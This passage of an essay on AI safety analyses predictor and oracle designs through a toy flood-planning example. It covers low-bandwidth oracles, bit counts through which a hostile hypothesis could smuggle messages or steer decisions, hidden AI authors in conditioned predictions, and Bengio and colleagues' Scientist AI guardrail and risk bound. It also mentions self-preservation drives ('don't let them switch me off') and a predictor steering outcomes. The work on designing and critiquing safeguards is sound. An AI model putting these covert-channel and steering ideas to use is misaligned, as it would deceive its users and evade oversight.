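The engineers can make sure that none of the dealer's words reach them. M can print only 1, 2 or 3, so they can write down the three outputs themselves and suppose each in turn. A choice among three outputs carries at most log₂ 3 bits, about 1.58, which is far too little for a persuasive argument or a computer virus. The low-bandwidth oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed alongside the counterfactual oracle, also can pass very little information to its users, because it chooses its answer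 from a short list.

A hostile agent can change a decision by shifting the credences, even if it sends no message. D contains no agent, but its predictor might have a hostile hypothesis like the ones Christiano described. Suppose this hypothesis moves 0.2 of credence from output 3 to output 1.

| | Credence in 1 | Credence in 2 | Credence in 3 | Score of X | Score of Z | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
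| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 6 |
| After | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 3.6 | 6 |

The town now builds X instead of the embankment. D does print 1, so the town would be lucky in this case, but with a similar program that printed 2 or 3, the same shift would leave it with a worthless scheme. X becomes the better choice once the credence in 1 passes 0.6, so a shift of slightly more than 0.1 is enough to change the decision. If the engineers knew that nobody could shift a credence by more than 0.1, they could safely rely on the comparison.

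The form of the report also affects how much information a hostile agent could pass to the user. Three credences in whole percentages that add up to 100 have 5,151 possible combinations, so they can carry about 12.3 bits. Written as probabilities to ten decimal places, they could carry about 65 bits. The predictor should therefore report only the name of the best of the three schemes, which carries at most 1.58 bits. Over a hundred such questions, the answers could still carry up to 158 bits, enough for about 20 characters of text.

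Even if the engineers list the possible outputs, the dealer can still influence what follows from each one. If they reason as though they had learned that M prints 2, they have to consider why a man who wants a flood would recommend two pumps, so their conclusion depends on his strategy. They can avoid this by holding the physical world fixed, but then M's output is no longer evidence about the rain.

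The town could also ignore the credences and choose the scheme with the best worst case, which is the embankment, with a score of 6 for every output. The town loses nothing by this under the original credences, because they favour the embankment too. But if the predictor had better information, such as the short proof about whether D prints 1, a town that used the credences would raise its average score to 8.6, while a town that ignored them would stay at 6. The town faces the same dilemma on a small scale, because it can escape the influence only by giving up the information.

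Listing doesn't work when the outputs are long texts, such as the answers in QACI. People could write eight plans and have the predictor choose one, which would give them only 3 bits of information, but they would never get a plan they hadn't thought of. If the predictor wrote the plans, people would be reading text that a hostile agent might have shaped. They could instead ask yes-or-no questions about a text without reading it. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, but a hostile agent could have written the text with those questions in mind.

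### Supposing that no hostile agent exists

Hubinger and colleagues think the most promising approach is to have the model predict people doing difficult work in a world without AIs. But a prompt can only specify what would appear in the data, and different worlds might produce the same data. A hundred newspaper reports that AI research has stopped could come from a world where it has stopped, or from one where a hidden AI writes the newspapers.

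Asking for something impressive makes this worse. Suppose the prompt includes this year's date and the start of a paper that solves a famous problem. Say that the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people writing such a paper this year, and 1 in 20,000 to a hidden hostile AI writing it. Both are unlikely, but once the model supposes that the paper exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is

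(1/20,000) / (1/10,000 + 1/20,000) = 1/3.

If people were ten times less likely to write the paper and the AI's chance stayed the same, this would rise to 5/6.

Asking only about the near future helps because there should be fewer powerful AI systems to write the text. But it limits the model to predicting what somebody might plausibly write soon, and asking for more brings back the suspicion about a hidden author. Hubinger and colleagues don't say whether it is better to predict the present or the future.

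They were also unsure whether the models of the time predicted the future at all. An early GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and an article could be classified as inauthentic when dated 2050 but authentic again when dated 2100. Labelling the training text with dates and web addresses might help, because a prompt could then specify a real future page more convincingly.

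For a fixed program like M, these remedies change the question. M's code contains the dealer, so supposing that he doesn't exist contradicts the code. The engineers could delete him and ask what the rest of M would print, but that would be a different program, as in Taylor's proposal to suppose different source code. M also has no date, so the nearest equivalent of a near-term question is to ask what the dealer would recommend after an hour's thought instead of a century's. That gives him less time both to scheme and to study the rain.

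### Treating stated goals as evidence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to train the predictor. The predictor is the central part of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. It takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*).

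Before training, an automated step sorts the data into facts and communication acts. Facts include measurements, proofs and the results of computations. A communication act is an instance of someone saying something. For example, when the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the predictor learns only that the society made this claim. It then has to explain why the society made it, and must consider the claim being true as one possible explanation.

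A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to write as if it had human drives, such as a wish to survive. If the training data instead record that somebody wrote "don't let them switch me off", the predictor has to explain that statement of a goal rather than continue it.

For the town, this separates "the dealer recommends one pump" from "one pump is enough". A good predictor might give the first statement a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.2. An engineer who asks about the second can benefit from what the dealer knows without having to trust him. This helps against hostile text that works by being believable. The dilemma remains for someone who needs to know what the dealer would recommend, because Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to model agents accurately, including their deceptions.

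The proposal also tries to prevent the predictor from steering its users for its own purposes. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this requirement with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published prediction of that chance, limited to between 1/4 and 3/4. Every prediction in that range therefore comes true, so a scheming predictor could choose among them to steer the number.

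To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues ask for a predictor whose answers don't change when one swaps futures that were equally likely beforehand. In the example, left and right can be swapped, so a predictor that pushes the number to the right at 3 must push it equally hard to the left at −3. It therefore can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still hold the number near 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. They don't expect a predictor to meet this condition throughout training, so they impose a version of it on the training process.

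A guardrail then checks each answer before anyone sees it. If p is the probability of some specified harm, the log-odds of the harm are ln(p/(1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer if the predictor forecasts that releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set amount. For example, a rise in p from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of the harm even behind its guardrail:

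P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the predictors that exist before training are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous predictors. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

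The result is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

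The theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent, but the illustration does. That assumption is doubtful because a single cause, such as the short piece of treacherous code that Demski worried about, could produce all the mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues count this case among the dangerous predictors they expect to be rare, but they have not proved that it is rare.

Christiano's argument challenges a different assumption of the safety case, that an ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail. The theorem measures danger by the credences this reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data, and those starting assumptions might favour short descriptions, as the universal predictor does. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the predictor for its explanations.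 The predictor would also expect the agent to do harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply is reasonable for a hostile agent in the user's own world, but weaker against the inhabitants of Christiano's simple universes, because they would also choose what their program predicts about harm.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts the data must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They assume nobody has chosen the data to mislead the predictor, and their argument doesn't cover misuse, adversarial questions or interactions between several predictors. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls, which might catch some of its mistakes.

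Even if all the assumptions held, the engineers would face the dilemma about M. An honest predictor would tell them which number the dealer would recommend. If the guardrail correctly predicted that revealing the number would lead to a flood, it would withhold it, and the engineers would learn nothing about M's output.
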